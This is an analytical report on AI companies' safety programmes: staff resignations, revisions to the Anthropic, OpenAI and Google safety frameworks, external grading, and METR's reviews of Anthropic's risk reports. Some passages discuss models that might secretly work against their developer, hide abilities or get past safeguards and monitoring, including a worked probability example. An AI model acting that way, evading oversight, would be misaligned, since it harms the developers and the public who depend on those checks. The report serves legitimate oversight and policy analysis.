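Whether the dismissals are evidence of drift depends on what the dismissed employees shared. If they passed on test results that OpenAI was trying to hide, the dismissals would show how the company treats unfavourable findings, which is one sign of drift. If they passed on security details or customers' data, a company with an excellent safety programme might also have dismissed them. Until someone establishes what they shared, the dismissals shouldn't count for or against OpenAI.

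The three cases could affect colleagues either way. A researcher who works with outside evaluators and doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong has a reason to share less. Without discussing the cases, OpenAI could limit this effect by telling its staff plainly what they may send to evaluators and whom to ask if unsure.

### Leaving Anthropic and staying there

The public evidence about Anthropic's teams comes more from resignations than from reorganisations. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, left in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he gave no specific reason for leaving, but he wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". According to Tech Brew (2026), he was worried about more than AI, had felt constant pressure to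 set aside what mattered most, and planned to study poetry.

Sharma's letter is consistent with a programme that was drifting, with one that was sound but rushed, and with his wanting a different life. The word "our" might refer to Anthropic or to people in general. Most lists of safety departures include Sharma, but his inclusion doesn't show what Anthropic's safety staff do. Intelligibberish calls him Anthropic's "safety lead", although he led one team.

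Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, was much more explicit. When he resigned in September 2026, he accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives by racing to build ever more powerful models. He would still have reason to object as long as Anthropic kept building such models, even if its safety programme kept perfectly to its purpose and the company published every unwelcome test result and delayed every second launch. His criticism is therefore poor evidence of drift, whatever one thinks of his argument.

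Many colleagues who stayed agreed with Coxon about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10% but judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. At OpenAI, Balesni posted a similar figure. Wang wrote in response to Coxon's resignation that it was hard to overstate the danger of "speeding towards RSI", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni, Wang and Korbak were still employees at the time.

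So people who stay don't necessarily think the risk is small. Hubinger and Coxon seem to disagree less about how dangerous AI may become than about where a worried person should work. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the whole industry to slow down, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has backed the idea. If each company goes fast because the others do, a safety team can do little about the pace, however well its own managers treat it.

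In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged staff who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. His advice has to be judged on the reasons for it, because he does not see what happens inside them. One reason to leave is that capable, well-meaning employees help a company build dangerous models and make it look responsible. But employees who stay can examine a model before outsiders see it and can sometimes get it changed.

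If many people took the advice to leave, those most willing to object would probably go first, and the remaining staff would challenge fewer launches. That would be a real loss, but a smaller one where objections have no effect anyway. An employee deciding whether to stay could look back over the past year for decisions that changed because a safety colleague objected. Finding several would be a good reason to stay. Robinson's account suggests that such objections rarely changed larger decisions at OpenAI.

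### What the witnesses complained about

| Witness | Spoke out | Complaint | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | May 2024, leaving OpenAI | New products came before safety | Speed and priorities |
| Miles Brundage | October 2024, leaving OpenAI | No developer is ready for AGI | The enterprise |
| Steven Adler | January 2025, after leaving OpenAI | The race to AGI is a risky gamble | The enterprise |
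| Zoë Hitzig | February 2026, leaving OpenAI | Advertising will wear down the company's promises | Drift, but toward revenue |
| Mrinank Sharma | February 2026, leaving Anthropic | Values are hard to act on | Unclear |
| Jacob Coxon | September 2026, leaving Anthropic | The companies are gambling with lives | The enterprise |
| David Robinson | October 2026, leaving OpenAI | Launches leave too little time for care | Speed |

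Adler complains that companies are racing one another. Fortune (2025) reported this alongside a similar warning from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who said that even the chief executives in the race admit that its winner might cause human extinction. Hitzig, a research scientist, raised the concern closest to drift. OpenAI had said that it would label advertisements in ChatGPT and would not let them influence its answers. Hitzig compared the company with Facebook and feared that it would not keep such pledges once it depended on advertising revenue. Comparing OpenAI's advertising rules from year to year would test this prediction.

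None of the seven says that a safety team had become a branch of the legal or communications department. This is only limited evidence against that kind of drift at the two companies, because people whose jobs have slowly filled up with compliance forms have less reason to write for a newspaper than people who think AI may kill everyone, and are more likely to change jobs and say nothing. The little that is known about such a change at Meta came from an unnamed insider and a former executive who approved of it.

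### How much a resignation can prove

One public resignation from a large company's safety team is weak evidence that its programme is bad, because such a company can expect one fairly often even when its programme is good. Suppose a well-run company has 200 safety staff, each with a 1% chance in any year of leaving and denouncing it. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. At a badly run company of the same size, where each person's chance is 5%, it is practically 100%. The number of denunciations is better evidence, since the well-run company should expect two a year and the badly run one ten.

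These figures are invented, and they wrongly treat each person's decision as independent. Coxon's resignation prompted many statements from people at other companies, and friends who work together often leave together, so five resignations in a month may have a single cause. Comparing companies would also require knowing how many safety staff each has, which changes with every reorganisation.

It usually helps to ask what a witness was in a position to see. Robinson can say how often his own colleagues had time to consider large changes, and Leike could say whether his team had enough computing power. Neither knew directly what Altman was thinking, so their statements about what the company's leaders cared about are inferences from what those leaders did. Outsiders who know the facts can make the same inferences.

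Leike and Robinson made similar complaints more than two years apart and from different parts of the company. Their agreement makes it more likely that pressure to launch was real and lasting. It is much weaker evidence of a decline, because the second complaint isn't obviously worse than the first. OpenAI may have always put launches first, and the people who notice may eventually leave. The two accounts also aren't fully independent, because Robinson was at OpenAI when Leike left and would have known what he said.

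Confidentiality also affects what witnesses say. In 2024 Kokotajlo gave up shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth because he would not sign an agreement never to criticise OpenAI. After the terms became public, Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and OpenAI released former employees from such agreements. The silence of people who left before then therefore doesn't show that they were content. By September 2026, current employees could say publicly that they were unhappy, but they still couldn't publish internal documents. The public therefore hears many opinions about OpenAI's culture and almost no accounts of particular meetings at which a named manager overruled a specific objection, though historians of these programmes need such accounts much more.

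Owning shares gives employees a reason to keep quiet even if they have signed no agreement to do so. OpenAI has been preparing to sell stock to the public, and an employee whose savings are mostly in the company would lose money if a damaging essay lowered its value. Someone who criticises the company despite that risk deserves a little more belief. But an early employee who has already sold millions of dollars' worth of shares can afford to speak, while a recent recruit with a mortgage and unvested stock may not be able to, even if the recruit ran the safety test that failed.

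## How companies' published safety promises changed

Published safety promises are easier to check than former employees' accounts of a company's culture, which outsiders usually have to take on trust. Companies date each version of their safety frameworks, so anyone can compare two versions and see which commitments were removed. The comparison shows what a company was willing to promise, but not whether it kept those promises.

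### Counting OpenAI's words

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied the vocabulary of 454 documents that OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025, including 424 articles on its website. They grouped related words, such as "safe" and "safety", and tracked 75 of these groups year by year. They also read the documents that mentioned ethics to see how OpenAI used the word.

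Some form of "ethics" appeared in 16 of the 424 articles, and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most was an announcement of a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber had included the word. In 2024 "safe" and its variants appeared 687 times, "risk" 386 times and "ethics" 7 times. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had absorbed ethics into talk of safety and alignment, which pushed aside questions about justice, and that this was ethics washing.

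The counts don't support such a strong conclusion because they are raw totals, and OpenAI published much more in 2024 than in its early years. Uses of "safe" rose nearly elevenfold between 2022 and 2024, but if the total number of words rose as much, "safe" was no more common than before. Comparing two words from the same year avoids this problem. For every 100 uses of "safe", "ethics" appeared about eight times in 2021, 0.3 times in 2023 and once in 2024. The ratio didn't decline steadily, and "ethics" appeared so rarely that one extra article could change it a lot. OpenAI's website didn't use the word before 2019, so the company is unlikely to have abandoned it.

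The yearly figures for "ethics" also add up to 16, the number of articles that used the word. Five of those articles used it more than once, so that row may count articles instead of mentions. Even so, the gap between "ethics" and "safe" would be very large.

The meaning of "policy" also changed. The word appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly as a technical term for the rule that determines a program's actions. By 2023 it more often meant a rule for people. Wilfley and colleagues noticed this because they also examined the phrases around each word. They also found that OpenAI's research publications mentioned ethics far more often than its website did (31 of 180), and that two of the three publications that mentioned it most had outside co-authors. So the company's vocabulary depends partly on who is writing and for whom.

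None of this shows what OpenAI's staff worked on. A team can test a product for bias without calling it ethics. Kate, whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, avoided the word to get product teams to cooperate. More talk of safety is also not in itself a move toward compliance.

A promise is better evidence than a company's choice of words because it commits the company to do something. Companies have weakened some promises by removing a duty or adding an exception, made others more exact, and replaced some promises to act with promises to report.

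### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic modelled its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) matched a set of dangerous capabilities with the protections required for them. Anthropic classified its models at the time as ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help.

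Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing development or delaying release if its models outpaced its protections. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's response to British government proposals, describes this commitment as perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. A footnote adds that, to avoid a "race to the bottom", Anthropic would not treat a catastrophic risk from its own models as acceptable just because other companies' models posed one too.

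The early revisions were smaller, but several loosened a duty that the company had missed or would soon have to meet. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one led to rushed tests. It had also promised tests that left a wide margin between a model and the danger point, but found that its tests in one area were not designed to establish that margin. The new version dropped the specific margin, which Anthropic said the science of testing was too immature to support. Both explanations are plausible, but the changes removed two standards that outsiders could use to see when the company fell short.

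In 2023 Anthropic had also promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. It dropped this promise in March 2025, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't come grouped in neat levels. In May it switched on ASL-3 protections, but no longer required its ASL-3 security to stop theft by employees with access to the systems that handle a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of outside users. That may be right, but a company that couldn't meet the old standard in time would also have had a reason to change it.

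In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still required the company to stop training a model if it lacked the necessary security, and in extreme cases to withdraw a released model or delete its weights. But a footnote reversed the company's earlier position on rivals. If a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own, because its contribution to the total risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

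### The rewrite of February 2026

The third version replaced most of this structure, and Anthropic gave three reasons. First, it had found the thresholds much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they were clearly safe, but the tests couldn't show that they were dangerous either. A long laboratory trial also gave an ambiguous result, and more powerful models had come out by the time such trials finished. Second, the American government had shown little interest in regulating AI safety. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

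Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure and defined ASL-4 so that it was easy to satisfy. Instead, it made separate lists of what it would do regardless of other companies and what it thought the whole industry should do. The industry list is much more demanding, and Anthropic does not commit to following it alone. The table compares the first policy with the version just before the rewrite and the one in force since July 2026.

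| Question | September 2023 | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action? | A model reaches a level of dangerous capability | A model reaches a threshold for weapons or AI research | Similar thresholds, but with a required argument instead of a list of controls |
| Must the company pause? | Yes, if protections fall behind | Yes, if it lacks the required security | Only in two situations that depend on rivals |
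| Who decides? | A new Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy | The chief executive and that officer, who then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same two people, but the board and the trust must approve a case that relies heavily on comparison with rivals |
| What does it publish? | Model cards for significant new models | Summaries of its reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk reports every three to six months, and progress on public goals |
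| May it relax if rivals do? | No | Possibly, with a public explanation | The duty to delay already depends on rivals |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) can require a delay in two situations, one where the company has a significant lead and one where all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that their models are safe. Both requirements apply only to models that can fully replace Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that contribute to a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

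Suppose that in the same month, Anthropic and two rivals each build a model that could automate AI research, and only one of the rivals has strong protections. Anthropic has no duty to delay its model, because it has no lead and one competitor lacks strong protections. This may well be the usual case, since several companies are close together at the front of the industry. The duty also doesn't cover a model that could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon but couldn't automate AI research. Anthropic promises to protect that model at least as well as ASL-3 required, but doesn't promise to hold it back until protections are good enough for the new danger.

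Anthropic argues that a careful company that stops alone may make the world less safe, because careless companies will then set the pace. Suppose each of five developers adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster. If each goes ahead because its own point seems small beside the other four, the total added risk is five points. Anthropic's 2023 footnote was meant to avoid this kind of race. But if the other four will go ahead whatever Anthropic does, stopping alone only reduces the risk to four points, and Anthropic loses much of its influence over them. The case for the new policy therefore depends on whether that influence would reduce the risk by more than the one point Anthropic adds by continuing.

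There is some evidence that Anthropic's promises influence its rivals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become more interested in it. But rivals that copy Anthropic's promises may also copy the exceptions. The claim of influence also supports what Anthropic would want to do for commercial reasons, so it needs better evidence than the company's own account.

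### From duties to reports

Anthropic strengthened some parts of the policy. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could decide to go ahead and then tell the board. They now need approval from both the board and the trust when much of their case for going ahead is that other companies' models are already dangerous. Anthropic must also explain in its risk reports why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and must acknowledge a serious risk even if it adds little to the industry's total risk.

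These reports can be substantial. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) spends more than 60 pages on whether its models might secretly work against the company. Its limitations section covers the possibility that the models have stronger hidden abilities than staff believe. A company that cared only about its reputation would have little reason to publish that.

When a risk report describes a protection, Anthropic promises either to keep its practice in line with the description or to "track and report" important departures from it. The company can therefore drop a protection without breaking this promise if it discloses the change, although under the policy it should also try hard not to raise the risk significantly. An outside review is compulsory only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers the most capable models and leaves out information a safety researcher would need.

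The Frontier Safety Roadmap works in a similar way. It lists goals that Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades itself on. One was to launch ambitious research projects on security, which Anthropic had done by early April, less than two months after the rewrite. That goal was easy to meet because the projects didn't have to succeed. Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals.

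Anthropic set a better goal for its filters for chemical and biological weapons. By January 2027, it aimed to find as many ways around them as all the outsiders in its bug bounty scheme, which pays people for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the results of several months of bounties. Readers can learn more from a nonbinding goal with a date and a comparison like this one than from a binding promise to take "appropriate" care.

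### A pause that no promise required

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), Amodei said the decision was proactive and not a response to an incident. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff into safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

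In April, Anthropic added a note that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and seven months later it did pause. This counts against the view that the February rewrite meant the company would never stop.

The delay doesn't show what Anthropic would do if stopping were expensive. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so the delay did not obviously cost the company money that day. Investors may have had other reasons to buy, though, and Amodei could not have been sure how they would react. A six-week delay also does little to answer people who object to Anthropic's work as a whole. Earlier that month, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters outside the company's offices had called for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI.

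Amodei proposed that the law should require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. Two days after the announcement, Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current, so the 14-day wait was not yet part of it. Outsiders could see from the old policy when the company had to stop, but under the new one they mostly find out about a stop when its chief executive announces it.

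### What OpenAI's risk levels meant

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. AGORA, a database of AI rules, summarises it in the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* as limiting the release or development of models according to their risk. Staff scored each model's risk from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would stop developing one that still scored critical.

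OpenAI's April 2025 revision looked like a large retreat. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing models above medium risk, but would now consider releasing those it judged "high risk" if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

The change was smaller than that comparison suggests, because the levels measured different things. The 2023 limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, whereas "High" in 2025 described what a model could do without them. Suppose a model could help a novice make a known poison, but filters block nearly all such help. Under the 2023 rules, staff might have scored it high without the filters and medium with them, so OpenAI could have released it. Under the 2025 rules, it has High capability, and OpenAI can release it if the filters are good enough.

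OpenAI's framework no longer sets a fixed score at which the company has to stop. OpenAI must now decide whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and much depends on who makes that judgment and how sure they must be. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the new requirements as stronger and the guidance as clearer. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written by a critic of the company, calls the new version clearly better than the old one, with a more sensible structure and much more about models that might work against OpenAI from inside. But it also calls the new version "totally inadequate", especially against that danger, and objects that the sections on safeguards give no required level of confidence, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI's description and this last objection can both be accurate, because the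 framework specifies more exactly what the company will examine but leaves more room for judgment about what result would stop a launch.

OpenAI also said it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risk had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Under these conditions OpenAI can't simply copy its competitors, but the least careful developer in the industry can still affect what OpenAI considers acceptable.

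The new framework no longer covered persuasion. OpenAI said it would instead deal with manipulation through its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and by watching for violations after release. Those restrictions work only if OpenAI catches the customers who break them, whereas a test before launch can reveal that a model is dangerously persuasive. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complained that the framework applied only to specific named dangers that OpenAI could measure. A clear list makes promises easier to check, but it leaves out dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for.

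A year later, OpenAI included manipulation again in a document it wrote for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons, the four risks that the European code for AI developers singles out. Critics who fear that compliance narrows safety work have to explain why, in this case, the compliance document covers a danger that the voluntary one had dropped.

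### Google's framework and its weapons pledge

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. Under the first version, if a model approached such a level before the protections were ready, Google would pause its development or release, or take other steps to control the danger. Under the February 2025 version, a response plan might include a pause. Google also said that whether it adopted the framework's measures could depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

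As at OpenAI, other parts of Google's policy became more exact. Google recommended a level of security for each capability. Before the general release of a model that had reached a critical level, staff had to write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risks were acceptable, and an internal governance body had to approve it. In September the company extended these reviews to large internal uses of models that could speed up AI research, which matters because a model can do damage before release. It also added harmful manipulation to its list of dangers, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list.

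Google's framework is weaker than Anthropic's on publication because it does not promise regular risk reports. Google does aim to inform governments if a model has reached a critical level and poses a serious risk to the public that the company has not dealt with.

On 4 February 2025, the day it released the second version, Google also dropped the promise in its 2018 AI principles not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms. The new principles do not list any banned uses. Instead, Google promises to use human oversight and due diligence to keep its work consistent with its users' goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

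Senior Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis wrote in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies should work with like-minded governments to support national security. Human Rights Watch replied that Google's decision showed why voluntary principles can't replace binding law. Ben Wagner had made a similar point in 2018.

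Google's new promise is weaker, because the old one ruled out even legal weapons. People who think democracies need AI weapons to deter attack may consider the change good for the public, and the wording can't settle whether they are right. The change is hard to describe as reputation management, because Google adopted the pledge to calm a protest by its own staff and must have expected criticism for dropping it. It makes more sense as a move toward government customers.

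### Which changes look like drift

Competition explains most of the weakened promises better than compliance does. All three companies revised their promises to take rivals' behaviour into account, and the rules they relaxed were mostly ones that could have slowed them down, such as a duty to pause.

However, dropping a promise also protects a company from being accused of breaking it, without making any model safer. If Anthropic had kept its 2023 wording and then trained a model without the required protections, critics could have quoted the policy, and lawyers might have used it to argue that the company had misled people. The revisions made shortly before a promise fell due, like those of March and May 2025, fit this explanation best. Drafts and emails from those months could show whether staff dropped the requirements because they were unnecessary or because the company was going to miss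 them.

Google's safety cases and Anthropic's comparison with the bug bounty should make a failure easier to notice, so more exact wording is not in itself a sign of drift. As Merton warned, an exact rule becomes a problem when staff keep following it after the danger has moved elsewhere. Anthropic gave a similar reason for making its rules more general in 2024, saying that specific test methods could soon become outdated.

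Replacing duties with reports is the change closest to the drift this report examines, because documents take the place of decisions. Bromley and Powell would expect the reports to multiply, since catastrophes that didn't happen are hard to measure. But unwelcome findings in a report are evidence against drift, and Anthropic's reports include some. The best test is how a company responds to a bad report. Reporting has partly served the purpose of the old promise if the company closes a serious gap described in a risk report or delays a model, but not if the same gap keeps appearing in reports while launches continue on schedule.

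Anthropic's changing definition of catastrophe is one sign that exact commitments are moving into the legal documents. In 2023 the company defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 2026 policy uses the "plain meaning" of catastrophic risk, gives existential threats as an example, and leaves any numerical definition in the law to separate compliance documents. The voluntary policy still goes well beyond the law in other ways, such as the detail of its reports and its public goals. But if later versions keep losing numbers, deadlines and duties to stop while the legal documents gain them, compliance staff will be in charge of the only promises that anyone can check.

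## Outside checks on whether AI companies keep their promises

Checking whether a company follows its published safety framework takes evidence about what its staff do, but most outsiders have to work from what the company publishes. They can score those documents against the company's promises, or notice that a promised document hasn't appeared. A few evaluators have recently read confidential files or worked in a company's offices. These evaluators see far more, but only on terms the company has accepted.

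### Promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 technology companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House, and Apple joined them a year later. The commitments included testing models for dangers before release, protecting unreleased model weights from theft and publishing reports on significant new models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed about their conduct.

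The sixteen companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, each scored at least 60%, so the other ten must have averaged less than 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

A company that scores zero may still protect its models, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence that it does. Companies have a good reason not to tell thieves how they guard a model, so the lowest scores are also the hardest to interpret. The Forum's members may score higher partly because they have large policy departments that write the kind of document that earns points under the rubric.

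The study's criticism of how the commitments were designed is better supported. Nobody set up a way to monitor the companies' actions or report them to the public, and much of the wording was so vague that careful readers could disagree about what would count as keeping a promise. After two years, public information still left it highly uncertain what most companies had done. The White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse avoided some of these mistakes.

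### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes grades for AI companies twice a year. For the July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts volunteered to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using research papers, company policies, news articles and a voluntary survey of the companies. The scores use the American grade scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 and a C 2.0. "Existential safety" in the table covers preparation for AI that could escape human control.

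| Company | Overall grade | Score | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | F |

Every company did better at sharing information than at preparing for the worst outcomes. This may be because producing documents is easier than improving safety, though the experts may also have set a higher standard for existential safety.

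Because the index comes out regularly, it could in principle show drift. OpenAI fell from C+ to C in the six months before July, but its score was only 0.02 below a C+, so slightly higher grades on one or two indicators could have kept it there. xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh is harder to dismiss. The experts also complained of "moving goalposts" because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

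The survey can produce claims that outsiders could check. In answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among the outside testers of its o3 model, and said it had given testers early versions as well as launch candidates. A journalist could ask the testers whether that was true. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

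The institute also isn't neutral about the industry, since it organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. That could make its grades harsh for every company, but it is less obvious why the institute would favour one large developer over another.

### A model without a safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, although it had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models. In early April, Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that Google put out such versions in a limited way to get feedback. By then, anyone with a free Gemini account could use the model. Doshi said Google had already tested it for safety and would publish a model card once it was generally available.

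Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. The card didn't mention the company's Frontier Safety Framework. A fuller version followed later that month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the safety commitments it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

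Doshi's explanation is partly reasonable, because an unfinished model may change before its final release, and a report on it would soon be out of date. But the harm a model can do depends much more on how many people can use it than on whether the company calls it experimental. A promise that required a report once a model had, say, a million users outside the company would have left less room for dispute. OpenAI relied on a different definition that April, when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because it did not consider the model "frontier".

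Google's three-week delay in publishing its report doesn't show that it skipped any tests, and one late report doesn't amount to drift. But model release dates and report publication dates are public, so a researcher could measure the delay for every major model since 2023. If one company's delays kept growing while its reports became less detailed, that would be good evidence of decline, and collecting it would require no leaks or interviews.

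### Right about the risk, for the wrong reasons

A company can publish a safety report on time and still argue its case badly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gave METR's opinion of Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by working against the company. Anthropic had rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

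METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk.

A reviewer can accept a company's conclusion and still reject the case for it. Anthropic built its case from several claims, including that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a disaster happens only if a model tries to cause one, has the ability and gets past the safeguards. The company in this example puts these chances at 5%, 1% and 10%, which multiply to 0.005%. A sceptical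 reviewer who agrees about ability but puts the other two chances at 50% and 80% gets 0.4%, and both might call the risk low.

The company then builds a model with a 50% chance of having the ability. The risk rises to 0.25% by the company's reasoning and to 20% by the reviewer's. The old conclusion was true, but it depended on the earlier model's weak abilities rather than on the doubtful safeguards, so it gives almost no reassurance about the new model.

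In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey's sample was small and its questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field. It would probably have disagreed based on the risk report's evidence alone.

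A programme that had drifted toward producing documents could easily make such mistakes, because its staff would know which conclusion they needed before they looked at the survey. Honest people working quickly in a young science could also make them, so the company's response is more informative than the mistakes themselves. Anthropic prepared changes to its report, and METR published reviews of both the original and the expected revision. Readers can therefore see what the company corrected after an outsider complained, but not whether the staff who run the next survey will do it better.

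For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even careful outside readers of the public report would have judged the monitoring too favourably.

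### Evaluators in Anthropic's offices

Until recently, outside testers often received only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late to catch incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Much of the risk also depends on things that testing the model alone won't reveal, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use it.

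In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR what it calls employee-like access. The six staff received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the team's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help criminals or competitors, so the company wants trusted outsiders to examine it and publish their reasoning.

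Redactions can stop readers from checking an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose this and listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers know roughly how much is missing but can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reported hardly any redactions that mattered to its conclusions.

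METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR had also read both the public and private versions of the August risk report. Brinsa (2026) describes how they differed in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

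The public wording was accurate, and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But most readers would not have guessed how close the figure was to the threshold. A company protecting its reputation would choose such wording, and so would a careful author following a policy based on whether that threshold has been crossed. Only someone with both documents could ask which reason explains the wording.

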